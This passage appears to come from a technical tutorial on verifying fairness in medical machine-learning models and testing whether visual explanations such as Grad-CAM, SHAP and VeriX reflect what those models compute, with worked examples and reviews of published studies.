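With w = 1, a woman with one visit and two diseases scores 5 and gets no place. The same record marked "man" scores 6 and gets a place, so the rule fails. With w = 0, the rule holds for everybody.

Individual fairness requires similar patients to get similar outputs. Verifiers usually set a tolerance δᵢ for each non-sensitive input:

for all n, n′, a, a′ with |nᵢ − n′ᵢ| ≤ δᵢ for every i: class(f(n, a)) = class(f(n′, a′)).

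If the tolerance is one visit, the score fails even with w = 0, because a second visit raises a patient's score from 5 to 6.

Group fairness compares rates across whole groups. One common version, equalised odds, appears in this form in Ghosh, Basu and Meel (2020), in *Justicia*, where g is the largest permitted gap:

|P(offer | group a, Y = y) − P(offer | group b, Y = y)| ≤ g, for y = 0 and y = 1.

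Y is 1 for patients who really need follow-up. The case y = 1 therefore compares sensitivity, the share of these patients who are offered follow-up, and the case y = 0 compares false positive rates.

Verifiers often call the first rule "counterfactual fairness", but the causal definition that Matt Kusner and colleagues gave in 2017 is more demanding. It concerns what the model would have predicted if the patient had belonged to the other group, and it also counts any other differences that would have resulted. Suppose women visit hospital less often than equally ill men. The woman in the example might then have had two visits as a man, and a score of 6. The score with w = 0 passes the flip test, because flipping her sex leaves her visits at one, but it fails the causal test. Checking the causal version requires a model of how sex affects hospital visits, which cannot be obtained from the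 network itself. Flipping can also create impossible records, such as a pregnant man.

### Flipping the attribute with FairNNV

FairNNV, the fairness module of NNV3, treats fairness as a kind of robustness. According to VeriVITAL's *Fairness Verification (FairNNV)*, the tool takes a real record, flips the sensitive attribute and lets the other numerical inputs vary by up to ε. It represents the resulting inputs as a star set and propagates them through the network. If every output stays in the original class, the tool certifies the record.

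Tumlin and colleagues tested the module on two small networks that predict from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The sensitive attribute was gender.

| Movement allowed in other inputs (ε) | Small network, certified | Medium network, certified |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 87% |
| 0.02 | 84% | 84% |
| 0.05 | 69% | 71% |
| 0.07 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.10 | 22% | 27% |

The first row barely needs a verifier. If only a two-valued attribute changes, the set contains a single record, and running the network on that record is enough. Proof becomes useful when ε is above zero and the set is infinite, but it also takes longer. Verifying the medium network took 0.7 seconds per record at ε = 0 and 99 seconds at ε = 0.10.

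The fall to 22% does not show that the small network discriminates against most people, because the check lets all the numerical inputs shift at once as well as flipping gender. If each input runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, a shift of 0.10 is a tenth of its range, or about seven years of age. Many people near the income threshold would change class under such a shift whatever their gender. A developer can separate the two effects by repeating the check without flipping gender.

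The original experiment in *FairNNV* (Tumlin, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2024) used 100 random records per network. With that sample size, a share of 89% has a 95% confidence interval from about 81% to 94%, so the two networks are indistinguishable. The certified shares at ε = 0 are also unexpectedly close to the networks' accuracies on all three datasets. On German credit data, for instance, the shares were 74% to 77% and the accuracies were 74% to 76%. This could happen if the program compared each result with the correct label instead of the network's own first answer, which would count ordinary mistakes as unfairness. According to the documentation, the program uses the network's own answer, but a reviewer should check the code before relying on the score.

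Tumlin, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues also retrained the census networks to make gender harder to infer from their predictions. The gap in sensitivity between men and women shrank by up to 0.144, but the certified shares generally fell. They suspect that the retraining worked for people like those in the data but failed where data were sparse. The two goals may also conflict. If other inputs differ between men and women, a network may equalise the groups' results by using gender to compensate, which the flip test forbids.

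### Proving fairness for every possible patient

A certificate for 100 records does not cover new patients. Khedr and Shoukry (2022), in *CertiFair*, instead search all possible pairs of similar people. They join two copies of the network into one, much as Athavale and colleagues did for global robustness, and add an output that is positive only if the two copies disagree. An ordinary verifier then looks for a pair that makes that output positive.

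Khedr and Shoukry divide the possible inputs by their categorical values, such as occupation and marital status, and report the share of combinations with no counterexample. An ordinary census network passed the flip test in only 1.77% of combinations. A network they then trained with a penalty for unequal treatment passed in 97.86%, while accuracy fell from 84.55% to 82.33%. The 1.77% is not directly comparable with FairNNV's 89%, because the networks differ and the results were counted differently. In Khedr and Shoukry's count, one violating record, real or hypothetical, fails a whole combination, and a combination that no living person has counts as much as a common one.

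They also allowed numerical inputs to differ slightly, and the retrained census network passed in 100% of combinations. Athavale and colleagues' objection to plain global robustness applies to this result too. Once the categorical inputs are fixed, no numerical input, such as blood pressure, can change the decision of a network that passes everywhere, which no clinician would want in a risk model.

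Their own rule avoids the problem by requiring the same answer only when the network's confidence exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, a credit network passed for gender and for age, in about 11 seconds each. But its accuracy was 71%, and a program that approved everyone would score 70% on this dataset, so the network may have passed because it rarely rejects anyone. On COMPAS, a dataset about predicting reoffending, the verifier still found counterexamples for ethnicity at a threshold of 0.99. The proof succeeded only at 0.999 and took almost three hours.

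### Group fairness needs a model of the population

Equalised odds compares error rates between groups, so no single pair of patients can violate it. A proof therefore needs both the network and a description of how common each kind of patient is.

Suppose a hospital simplifies its rule and offers follow-up to anyone who has both frequent visits and a chronic disease. If 50% of men and 30% of women are frequent visitors, and 40% of each group have a chronic disease independently of their visits, the rule selects 20% of men and 12% of women. The ratio of women's to men's selection rates is 0.6, although the rule never uses sex. If the developer assumes in the population model that visits don't depend on sex, the calculated ratio is 1 and the same rule passes the fairness check.

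*Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) presents FairSquare, a tool that does this calculation for continuous inputs. FairSquare fills the region of selected people with boxes, adds up the boxes' probabilities, and does the same for the people not selected. This gives lower and upper bounds on the ratio, which tighten until the ratio is certainly above or below the limit.

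The FairSquare evaluation used 13 small programs that predict income, each with three population models. It counted a program as fair if women's selection rate was more than 0.85 times men's. FairSquare solved 32 of the 39 problems within its time limits. With independent inputs, it solved 11 programs and proved all of them fair. Under the two models with correlations, it proved 10 cases fair and 11 unfair. The unfair cases included several decision trees that never use a person's sex. The largest neural networks had three inputs and two hidden neurons, and FairSquare could not solve them under any population model.

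Justicia calculates the probabilities for rules built from true-or-false statements, and it can handle combined groups, such as women of one ethnic background. Ghosh and colleagues illustrate the problem with a decision tree for health insurance that uses only fitness and income. It selects people under 40 with probability 0.72 and people over 40 with probability 0.18. (Medical readers should beware of their vocabulary: they use "positive predictive value" for the share of a group that the model selects. In medicine it means the share of selected patients who have the condition.)

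VeriFair, from *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018), samples from the population model, so unlike FairSquare, it has a small chance of giving a wrong answer. *Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification* (2022) uses star sets to find the accepted regions, then weights those regions by each group's distribution. FairNNV does not yet support group fairness.

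### Proofs on health records

The experimental results above come from census, credit, banking, court or law school data. The main medical exception is Heritage Health, a public dataset that *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (2024) describes as 218,415 records of hospital stays. The usual task is to predict whether a patient's Charlson Comorbidity Index, a measure of serious long-term illness, is above zero.

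*Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues, 2020) includes these records among its datasets. Its method splits the work between two parties, which could suit a hospital that shares data with a developer.

1. A regulator or hospital defines which patients count as similar, for example those who match on everything except race and differ only slightly in numerical inputs.
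2. The hospital trains an encoder that turns each record into a list of numbers and places similar patients close together. For each patient, it calculates a radius that contains everyone similar.
3. The developer proves that the classifier gives the same answer throughout that radius.

The last step checks ordinary local robustness, so the developer needs neither the original record nor the definition of similarity. On their datasets, Ruoss and colleagues increased the share of certified people by up to 72.6% compared with standard training. Each certificate covers one person and has no chance of error from sampling.

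*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) also uses Heritage Health, with gender as the sensitive attribute, but its guarantee is statistical and allows a 10% chance of failure. Neither experiment tests treatment decisions. A model that predicts an illness index equally for men and women could still be used in a programme that treats them differently.

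### Why these proofs say little about images

A model that reads X-rays has no separate input for race or sex to flip, but the image itself can reveal both. Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported in 2022 that networks could predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.91 to 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT and 0.81 for mammograms. Predicting race from body-mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, so body size does not explain the result. Networks can also infer sex from chest X-rays, where breast tissue is often visible.

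A model's ability to infer race from images does not prove that a disease detector uses race. To test whether it does, a developer would need pairs of images that differ only in the patient's race or sex. A generative model could produce them, but, as with generated tumours, the reliability of the proof would depend on the quality of the images.

Developers of imaging models therefore rely mainly on subgroup analysis, measuring performance separately by sex, age, ethnicity, site or equipment. Researchers have found large gaps this way. Esther Puyol-Antón and colleagues tested a network that outlines the heart in MRI scans on 5,903 people from the UK Biobank, of whom 81% were white. The network's outlines overlapped with a human expert's by about 94% for white people and 86% to 89% for other ethnic groups. In 2021, Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that chest X-ray classifiers wrongly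 reported "no finding" more often for women, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes.

Closing a fairness gap at one hospital may not close it elsewhere. In 2024, Yuzhe Yang and colleagues trained chest X-ray models with several methods for reducing these gaps. The methods worked on data similar to the training data, but the models that were fairest on that data were often not the fairest at new hospitals.

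A developer can still use proofs to compare groups, by calculating for each group the share of scans whose diagnosis is certified as robust to noise. A much lower share for women would mean that their diagnoses are harder to guarantee.

### When sex or age should change the answer

A model's output should not be required to stay the same when an attribute changes if that attribute carries medical information. Laboratories estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product of muscle, and women have less muscle on average. For a 60-year-old with a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL, the standard 2021 CKD-EPI equation gives an estimate of about 69 for a man and 52 for a woman. A value that stays below 60 for three months indicates chronic kidney disease. Flipping the sex therefore correctly changes the decision, and a model trained to pass the flip test would miss disease in women or falsely detect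 it in men. The equation also uses age.

Race is a different case. The 2009 version of the equation multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients, which raised an estimate of 55 to 64, out of the range for disease. The 2021 version dropped race. A verifier would have found the same kind of counterexample for sex and for race, and people would have needed medical and ethical judgement to decide which one was a fault.

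A more precise specification can keep the legitimate effect of sex, which acts through kidney function, and rule out any other. The developer can calculate kidney function outside the network with the sex-specific equation, supply the result as an input, and require proof that the remaining sex input makes no difference to the output.

### Equal error rates against calibration

Two reasonable fairness requirements for groups can also be incompatible. If a model flags patients for follow-up with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both sexes, but a larger share of men need follow-up, then a flagged man is more likely to need it than a flagged woman. The model meets a requirement for equal error rates but not one for equal positive predictive value.

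| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients who need follow-up | 100 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 80 | 240 |
| Wrongly flagged | 90 | 70 |
| Share of flagged patients who need it | 47% | 77% |

The model satisfies equalised odds exactly, yet a flag means something different for each sex. To raise the women's figure to 77% without missing more of them, it could wrongly flag only about 23 women. Their false positive rate would then be 2.6% against 10% for men. If p is the share of a group that needs follow-up, the last row equals

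sensitivity × p / (sensitivity × p + false positive rate × (1 − p)).

With equal error rates, this differs whenever p differs, unless the model makes no false alarms.

The same conflict affects risk scores that are calibrated within each group, meaning that 30% of the women and 30% of the men given a risk of 30% are ill. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in 2016 that such a score cannot also meet two other conditions together, which are that ill women and ill men have the same average risk score and that healthy women and healthy men do too. The only exceptions are when the score predicts perfectly or the illness is equally common in both groups.

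*Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) favours equal error rates for allocating resources, arguing that patients with similar needs should have a similar chance of being identified. That is a good argument for a follow-up programme, but calibration seems more important when a doctor tells a patient "your risk is 30%", because the number has to be true for that patient's group. Equal selection rates are harder to defend in either case. In the table, the model flags 17% of women and 31% of men, and equalising these rates would mean missing men in need or flagging more women who are not in need. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), which audits models on several datasets including hospital readmissions, also cautions that equal flagging is not a clinical standard of fairness when groups differ in need.

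All these measures also depend on the choice of label. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that a widely used US algorithm predicted health costs as a stand-in for health needs. Black patients had lower costs than equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated their needs even where it predicted costs correctly. A fairness proof based on costs would have missed this problem. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

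### How small groups limit the analysis

Suppose a cancer detector finds 90% of tumours overall, and 17 of 20 (85%) in patients from one ethnic minority. The 95% confidence interval for the 85% runs from about 64% to 95%, so the detector could work slightly better for this group than overall, or it could miss more than a third of the group's tumours. If it had found 170 of 200, the interval would narrow to between 79% and 89%.

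A study needs about 680 patients with tumours in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference in sensitivity between 90% and 85%. If 2% of the people scanned have a tumour, the study must scan about 34,000 people per group. A finding of "no significant difference between subgroups" is therefore weak evidence of fairness unless the report gives the confidence intervals. The FDA asks manufacturers for results by subgroup. The number of patients with the disease in each group matters more than the total number tested.

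Combining attributes makes the groups smaller still. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations, so 1,000 patients with tumours, spread evenly, would leave only 25 in each. Testing all 40 at the usual 5% level would also produce about two false alarms in a perfectly fair model. The developer can limit both problems by choosing the most important groups in advance and treating gaps in other groups as provisional until they are checked on new patients.

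In small groups, the computer's arithmetic can determine whether a model passes a fairness audit. *Same Model, Different People* examines how the numerical settings under which a model runs change decisions for patients near the cutoff. In a group of 20, one changed decision moves the sensitivity by five percentage points, which equals the gap that the audit tolerates. The paper's main concern is that a developer could try several settings and report the one that passes. Fixing the settings and the cutoff before the analysis prevents this, and publishing the code lets others check the analysis. Roy, Chavan and Girmachew (2026), in *KAISEN*, published the code for their audit of clinical risk models on synthetic patients, including a script that generates every reported number from saved results.

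## Making visual explanations and testing whether they are faithful

Subgroup analysis can show that a cancer detector misses more tumours in one group of patients, but not which features of their scans cause these errors. Visual explanations, such as heatmaps, are an attempt to identify those features. Different heatmap methods calculate quite different quantities, and some produce pictures that barely depend on the model, so a heatmap may not show where the model "looked", although people often read it that way. A developer should therefore check a heatmap's faithfulness, which is how far it reflects what the model computes, before relying on it.

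### Gradients and integrated gradients

Gradient saliency measures how fast the score for a class changes when a single pixel changes slightly. If F is the score for "tumour", the heat at pixel i is

Sᵢ = |∂F/∂xᵢ|.

One backward pass through the network gives this number for every pixel. Colour images have three values per pixel, and *Explainable AI in Healthcare* notes that developers usually display the largest of the three gradients. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques for Visualizing Deep Learning* (Bhati, Neha and Amiruzzaman, 2024) points out that the map does not separate pixels that support the diagnosis from those that count against it.

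A gradient also describes only very small changes. The dosing network from the earlier examples, d(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1), has a gradient of −1 at x = 1.5, so a slightly higher input would lower the dose. But the dose is 0.5 at x = 1.5 and zero at x = 0, so compared with an input of zero, the input raised the dose.

Integrated gradients measures this second effect. It compares the image x with a baseline b, often a black image, and averages the gradient along the straight line between them:

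IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × (average of ∂F/∂xᵢ from b to x).

For the dosing network, the gradient is 1 for the first two thirds of the way from 0 to 1.5 and −1 for the last third. The average gradient is 1/3, and 1.5 × 1/3 = 0.5, exactly the change in dose. In the same way, the values for all pixels always add up to the difference between the two scores.

The method needs many gradients per image, and *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging* lists it among the slower ones. A black baseline can cause a more serious problem. It makes xᵢ − bᵢ zero for every black pixel, so those pixels get no heat however much the model relies on them. The air around a collapsed lung looks dark on an X-ray, so a black baseline is a poor choice for a model that detects collapsed lungs.

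### Grad-CAM

A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of small grids called feature maps, each of which responds to a pattern learned in training. Grad-CAM, the usual choice in medical imaging, gives each map Aₖ a weight equal to its average gradient and then adds the weighted maps together:

αₖ = average of ∂F/∂Aₖ over the grid,

heat = ReLU(α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …).

Suppose there are two maps of 2 by 2 cells. The last column gives the result of HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies each cell by its own gradient instead of by the average gradient.

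| Cell | Map 1: value, gradient | Map 2: value, gradient | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4, −0.2 | 0, −0.25 | 2 | 0 |
| Top right | 0, 0.8 | 3, −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 1, 0.6 | 1, −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Bottom right | 0, 0.8 | 2, −0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The average gradients are 0.5 for map 1 and −0.25 for map 2, so Grad-CAM gives the top left cell a value of 0.5 × 4 − 0.25 × 0 = 2, the highest in the heatmap. But the gradient of map 1 in that cell is negative, so a stronger response there would lower the tumour score. The heatmap doesn't show this because Grad-CAM averages each map's gradients over the whole grid.

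The software then enlarges the grid to the size of the image. DenseNet-121, a common network for chest X-rays, ends with a 7-by-7 grid for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. The smooth blobs in a typical Grad-CAM picture come from this enlargement and cannot trace the edge of a small nodule.

### SHAP values for a patient's record

Records have no pixels to colour, so developers usually draw a bar for each entry, such as age or number of visits. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, sets the length of each bar with a rule from game theory for dividing winnings among players. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the entries in the set S have this patient's values and the other entries come from a group of comparison patients. For a record with n entries, the value of entry i is

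φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S and i) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. In effect, SHAP fills in the patient's entries in every possible order and averages the change that entry i makes.

The hospital rule offers follow-up only to people with both frequent visits and a chronic disease. Among the men in that example, 50% were frequent visitors and 40% had a chronic disease, so the average output is 0.2. For a patient who has both, filling in the visits first raises the output from 0.2 to 0.4, and filling in the disease then raises it to 1. In the other order, the disease raises it from 0.2 to 0.5, and the visits then raise it to 1. Averaging each factor's increases over the two orders gives (0.2 + 0.5)/2 = 0.35 for the visits and (0.6 + 0.3)/2 = 0.45 for the disease.

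If the comparison group is the women, of whom only 30% were frequent visitors, the visits get 0.49 and the disease 0.39. The visits now have the longer bar, even though the rule and the patient are the same. A SHAP chart is hard to interpret unless it is labeled with the comparison group. The calculation also grows quickly with the number of entries. Thirty entries have more than a billion subsets, so software usually samples the subsets or uses a shortcut that works for decision trees.

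### Images that flip the diagnosis

A counterfactual image is an altered version of the patient's scan that gets a different diagnosis from the model. The smallest such alteration is usually faint noise that means nothing to a radiologist. Developers therefore search only among images that a generative model G can produce from a code z:

find z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖ + λ × loss(f(G(z)), other diagnosis).

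The first term keeps the image close to the original scan, the second pushes the model towards the other diagnosis, and λ sets the balance between them. In 2021, Joseph Paul Cohen and colleagues used a related method on chest X-rays. They moved the code step by step in the direction that changed the classifier's score and showed the resulting images as a short animation.

It is easy to confirm that the diagnosis flips by running the model on the new image, but harder to tell which visible changes caused the flip. If patients with large hearts often have pacemakers, the generator may add a pacemaker as it enlarges the heart. Undoing one change at a time and rerunning the model can separate their effects.

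| Method | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | Which pixels would alter the score if they changed very slightly? |
| Integrated gradients | How much does each pixel contribute to the difference from the baseline image? |
| Grad-CAM | Which broad regions contain patterns that raise the score? |
| SHAP | How much does each entry move the output away from the comparison group's average? |
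| Counterfactual image | What would have to look different for the diagnosis to change? |

### Randomising the weights

An edge detector outlines the ribs and heart in a chest X-ray, and a viewer could easily mistake the outline for an explanation of a model's prediction. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check for this problem. The developer replaces the weights of the network's last layer with random numbers, redraws the heatmap, and repeats this for each earlier layer until nothing learned remains. If the heatmap still looks much the same, it cannot explain what the model learned.

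Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) ran this test on eight methods in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They trained networks to detect collapsed lungs on one public set of 10,675 chest X-rays and pneumonia on another of 14,863. A method passed if its map from the fully random network differed from the original map at least as much as the maps of two different patients typically do. Five of the eight methods failed on collapsed lungs and two on pneumonia. Grad-CAM passed on both. XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels, failed on both. This is probably because it divides the image into regions before it uses the network, and those regions follow the anatomy whatever the weights are.

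*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports a better result for a transformer that classifies images. Two measures of correlation showed that the maps changed greatly after randomisation.

This test can only rule methods out. A program that turned the weights into a random pattern of colours would explain nothing, but it would pass because its picture would change completely when the weights changed.

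### Deleting what the picture highlights

If a heatmap is faithful, hiding the image regions it marks as hottest should change the model's output more than hiding random regions. In the deletion test, the developer removes patches of the image, hottest first, and records the model's confidence at each step. The area under the confidence curve should be small. The insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the hottest patches first, so a large area is better.

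Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, applied both tests to a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into malignant, benign and no lesion. They removed patches in several ways, including painting them black and attention masking, which leaves a patch out of the transformer's calculation altogether. These are some of their areas for deletion:

| Order of removal | Black patches | Attention masking |
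|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

With black patches, no method clearly beat a random order. The black was far darker than anything in the real scans, so the model's confidence probably fell sharply wherever the patches were. With attention masking, all four methods beat the random order. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on how patches are removed, but the same two methods rank highest in both columns, and the gaps between them are well within the statistical error. The results show more clearly that a badly chosen way of hiding patches can make a useful heatmap look worthless. HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM here, although its designers meant it to be more faithful.

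The test set had only 116 scans, and the model classified 57% of them correctly. A heatmap can be faithful to a mediocre model, but the ranking may differ for a more accurate model.

Attention masking works only for transformers. For other networks, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed deleting the highlighted pixels from all the training images and retraining the network. This removes the problem of unfamiliar images, but the retrained network is not the one the hospital will use. A later method, ROAD, replaces the deleted pixels with values that fit their surroundings.

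Comparison with a random order is essential for any method. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* reports a related test on chest X-rays in which Grad-CAM scored 0.594, a random mask 0.683 and a variant of integrated gradients 0.735 (higher is better). The paper advises caution about the test because Grad-CAM's pictures looked more focused. That caution may be right because the test can mislead, but a focused picture is not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

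A faithful explanation can also fail a deletion test. If a scan has two tumours and either one is enough for the model to answer "malignant", hiding one leaves the answer unchanged. Hiding both would show that the model uses them.

### Adding noise and retraining

Two scans of the same patient should get similar explanations if the model gives them the same answer. To test this, a developer can add noise to a scan at the level measured on the hospital's scanners, redraw the heatmap many times and measure how much it varies. Heatmaps based on gradients often vary a lot. For example, the dosing network gives a dose of 0.99 at both x = 0.99 and x = 1.01, but its gradient is 1 at the first point and −1 at the second. SmoothGrad reduces the problem by averaging the gradients of many noisy copies of the scan. Researchers have also altered images in ways that are too faint to see but greatly change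 the heatmap.

An unstable heatmap may still be faithful, because the slope of the dosing network does reverse at x = 1. But it is a poor guide to how the model will process this patient's next scan.

Arun and colleagues tested another kind of stability by training the same type of network twice and comparing the heatmaps by structural similarity, where identical images score 1. For collapsed lungs, the heatmap methods scored between 0.18 and 0.64, while two networks trained to outline the disease itself scored 0.98. It is less clear that the low scores count against the heatmaps, because two networks with the same accuracy can rely on different features, and faithful heatmaps should then differ. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that the heatmaps need not match, though they consider some agreement desirable.

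### Agreement with radiologists

Researchers often compare heatmaps with outlines drawn by experts. This measures plausibility, which is how closely the explanation matches what a doctor would expect. If a model relies on a hospital's marker, a faithful heatmap would highlight the marker and therefore score badly against the outline of the disease.

Arun and colleagues measured the overlap with a score that reaches 1 for a perfect match.

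| Source of the highlighted area | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heatmap method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average position of the disease in other patients | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heatmap method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Marking where the disease usually appears, without using the patient's image, did better than most heatmap methods. XRAI scored highest although it had failed the randomisation test on both datasets, so a method can produce convincing locations without depending much on what the model learned. None of the eight methods passed every test. If a clinician needs to know where the disease is, Arun and colleagues recommend training a network to locate it.

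Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, added a comparison with radiologists. They tested seven saliency methods on ten findings in CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and other radiologists independently outlined the same findings. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its overlap with the reference was on average 26.6% lower than the other radiologists' in the preprint and 24.0% lower in the version published in October 2022. For lung lesions, which tend to be small, the gap in the preprint was 76.2%. Grad-CAM beat the radiologists on two of the ten findings, collapsed air sacs and consolidation.

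The model recognised tubes, pacemakers and other devices almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.969, but the hottest point of the heatmap fell on the device in only 35.7% of cases. Saporta and colleagues caution that either the model or the heatmap method could be at fault. A hospital may get worse results, because these figures come from 30 networks combined, and single networks overlapped less with the reference on every finding.

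The same uncertainty affects *Saliency of breast lesions in breast cancer detection using artificial intelligence* (Pertuz, Ortega and colleagues, 2023), which applied Grad-CAM to four detection systems using mammograms from 191 Finnish women with breast cancer and 191 without. The most accurate system had an AUC of 0.69, but its heatmaps overlapped least with the lesions, with a median of 4.2%, even though the researchers set the heatmap thresholds to maximize the overlap. They suggest that this system draws on wide areas of the breast. Grad-CAM may instead misrepresent the system, and we can't tell which explanation is right without a deletion test.

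### Transformers and models that answer in words

Transformers can provide another visual explanation with little extra work, because software can display their attention weights for the patches of an image as a heatmap. *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025) compared such maps with Grad-CAM on an older type of network. A radiologist who did not know which method had produced each map judged that only 37 of 150 Grad-CAM maps marked the right slice of the scan and none marked the core of the lesion.

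That rating measured plausibility. Poolpol and colleagues tested faithfulness on the same kind of transformer and found that Grad-CAM did better than attention, with a deletion area of 0.336 against 0.407 (lower is better). Much of this advantage arises because Grad-CAM produces a separate map for each diagnosis, while attention produces one map for all of them. When they averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three diagnoses, its deletion area rose to 0.475, close to the 0.512 for a random order. An attention map alone therefore cannot explain why the model classified a scan as malignant rather than benign.

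Attention looks much less useful in vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested several on chest X-rays, including three versions of MedGemma, a medical model with 4 billion parameters. They covered each of 256 image patches in turn with grey, recorded how much the model's preference for its answer changed, and compared these changes with the attention map. For the original MedGemma, the rank correlation was −0.10, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Integrated gradients did no better. On another dataset, the correlation for attention was about 0.06. Both values are so close to zero that the attention maps give almost no information about which patches matter.

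A positive correlation can also mislead. LLaVA-RAD, another of the models, had a correlation of 0.14, but its answers stayed the same 99.1% of the time when it could not see the image, so the image had hardly any influence to explain.

Sadanandan and Behzadan also report that two ordinary X-ray classifiers pass their protocol, which they take as evidence that the test works. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the hottest point on one classifier's heatmaps fell inside the radiologists' outline in 37.5% of cases, compared with up to 51% for MedGemma's best maps. The paper also does not report the correlation with patch importance for either classifier, so it is unknown whether a good heatmap would have passed that part of the test.

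A developer can test whether a region of an image matters to a model without using a heatmap. Sadanandan and Behzadan covered the area that radiologists had marked and compared the effect with that of covering a random area of the same size. For CheXagent, a chest X-ray model, covering the marked area had a much larger effect in one dataset, but the difference was not clear in another.

### Explanations that come with a proof

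Heatmaps need these tests because nothing in their construction guarantees a link between heat and the model's answer. Formal verification can supply one. Instead of scoring every pixel, a verified explanation identifies a set of inputs that is enough to fix the answer. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, define it for a perturbation radius ε. For a classifier, a set A of inputs explains the answer at x if

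for all x′ with x′ᵢ = xᵢ for i in A, and |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every other i: class(f(x′)) = class(f(x)).

The explanation is minimal if removing any input from A breaks the guarantee. The formula is the same as the one for local robustness, except that the inputs in A are held fixed.

Suppose a model flags a scan when 2a + b + c is at least 5.5, where a, b and c are the brightness of three regions. A patient's scan has a brightness of 2 in each region, so the score is 8, and each value may change by up to 1. VeriX checks the inputs one at a time and frees each one that it can.

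1. If only c changes, the score stays at 7 or more, so VeriX frees c.
2. If b and c both change, the score stays at 6 or more, so it frees b too.
3. If a changes as well, the score can fall to 4, so a has to stay fixed.

The explanation is region a alone. The failed check also produces a counterfactual, the scan with a value of 1 in every region, which the model doesn't flag. But if VeriX starts with a, it can free a, because the score stays at 6 or more. It then cannot free b or c, because changing either one along with a could lower the score to 5, so the explanation is b and c. Both explanations are correct and minimal, although they have no region in common. VeriX begins with the inputs that affect the output least, which usually leads to a smaller explanation.

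Wu and colleagues used the verifier Marabou for these checks. A sound but incomplete verifier also gives a valid explanation, but a larger one, because the method must keep an input fixed whenever the verifier returns "unknown". The average explanation contained 181 of 784 pixels and took 175 seconds for handwritten digits, and contained 357 of 1,024 pixels and took 854 seconds for traffic signs. Some of the fixed pixels in the digits were in the empty background, because a white stroke there could turn a 2 into another digit. A heatmap of the strokes alone would miss these pixels. Absent features matter in medicine too, since a doctor rules out a collapsed lung by seeing no air around the lung.

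### FAME, and how far verified explanations scale

VeriX calls the verifier once for each pixel. At the speed of the traffic sign experiment, explaining a CT slice of 512 by 512 pixels would take about two and a half days, even with a network far too small to analyze it. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) describes VeriX+, which saves time by testing batches of inputs together.

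*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses linear bounds to free many inputs at once. In the example above, the score is 2.5 above the threshold. Changing b or c can lower it by up to 1 each, and changing a can lower it by up to 2. A single calculation shows that b and c can be freed together, because their combined effect is at most 2. Checking each input separately would not be enough, since a and b are each safe to free alone but together could lower the score by 3. FAME repeats the calculation, and each round can give tighter bounds and free more inputs.

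| Network | Parameters (approximate) | VeriX+: inputs fixed, time | FAME: inputs fixed, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 8,000 | 280, 14 s | 225, 9 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 3,300 | 160, 57 s | 122, 6 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 31,000 | 313, 56 s | 333, 5 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 4,400 | 338, 185 s | 322, 7 s |

FAME was faster on all four networks and gave smaller explanations on three. Its explanations are not guaranteed to be minimal, because linear bounds can miss inputs that are safe to free. Boumazouza and colleagues can then run VeriX+ to remove those inputs, but for the last network this raises the time from 7 seconds to 138.

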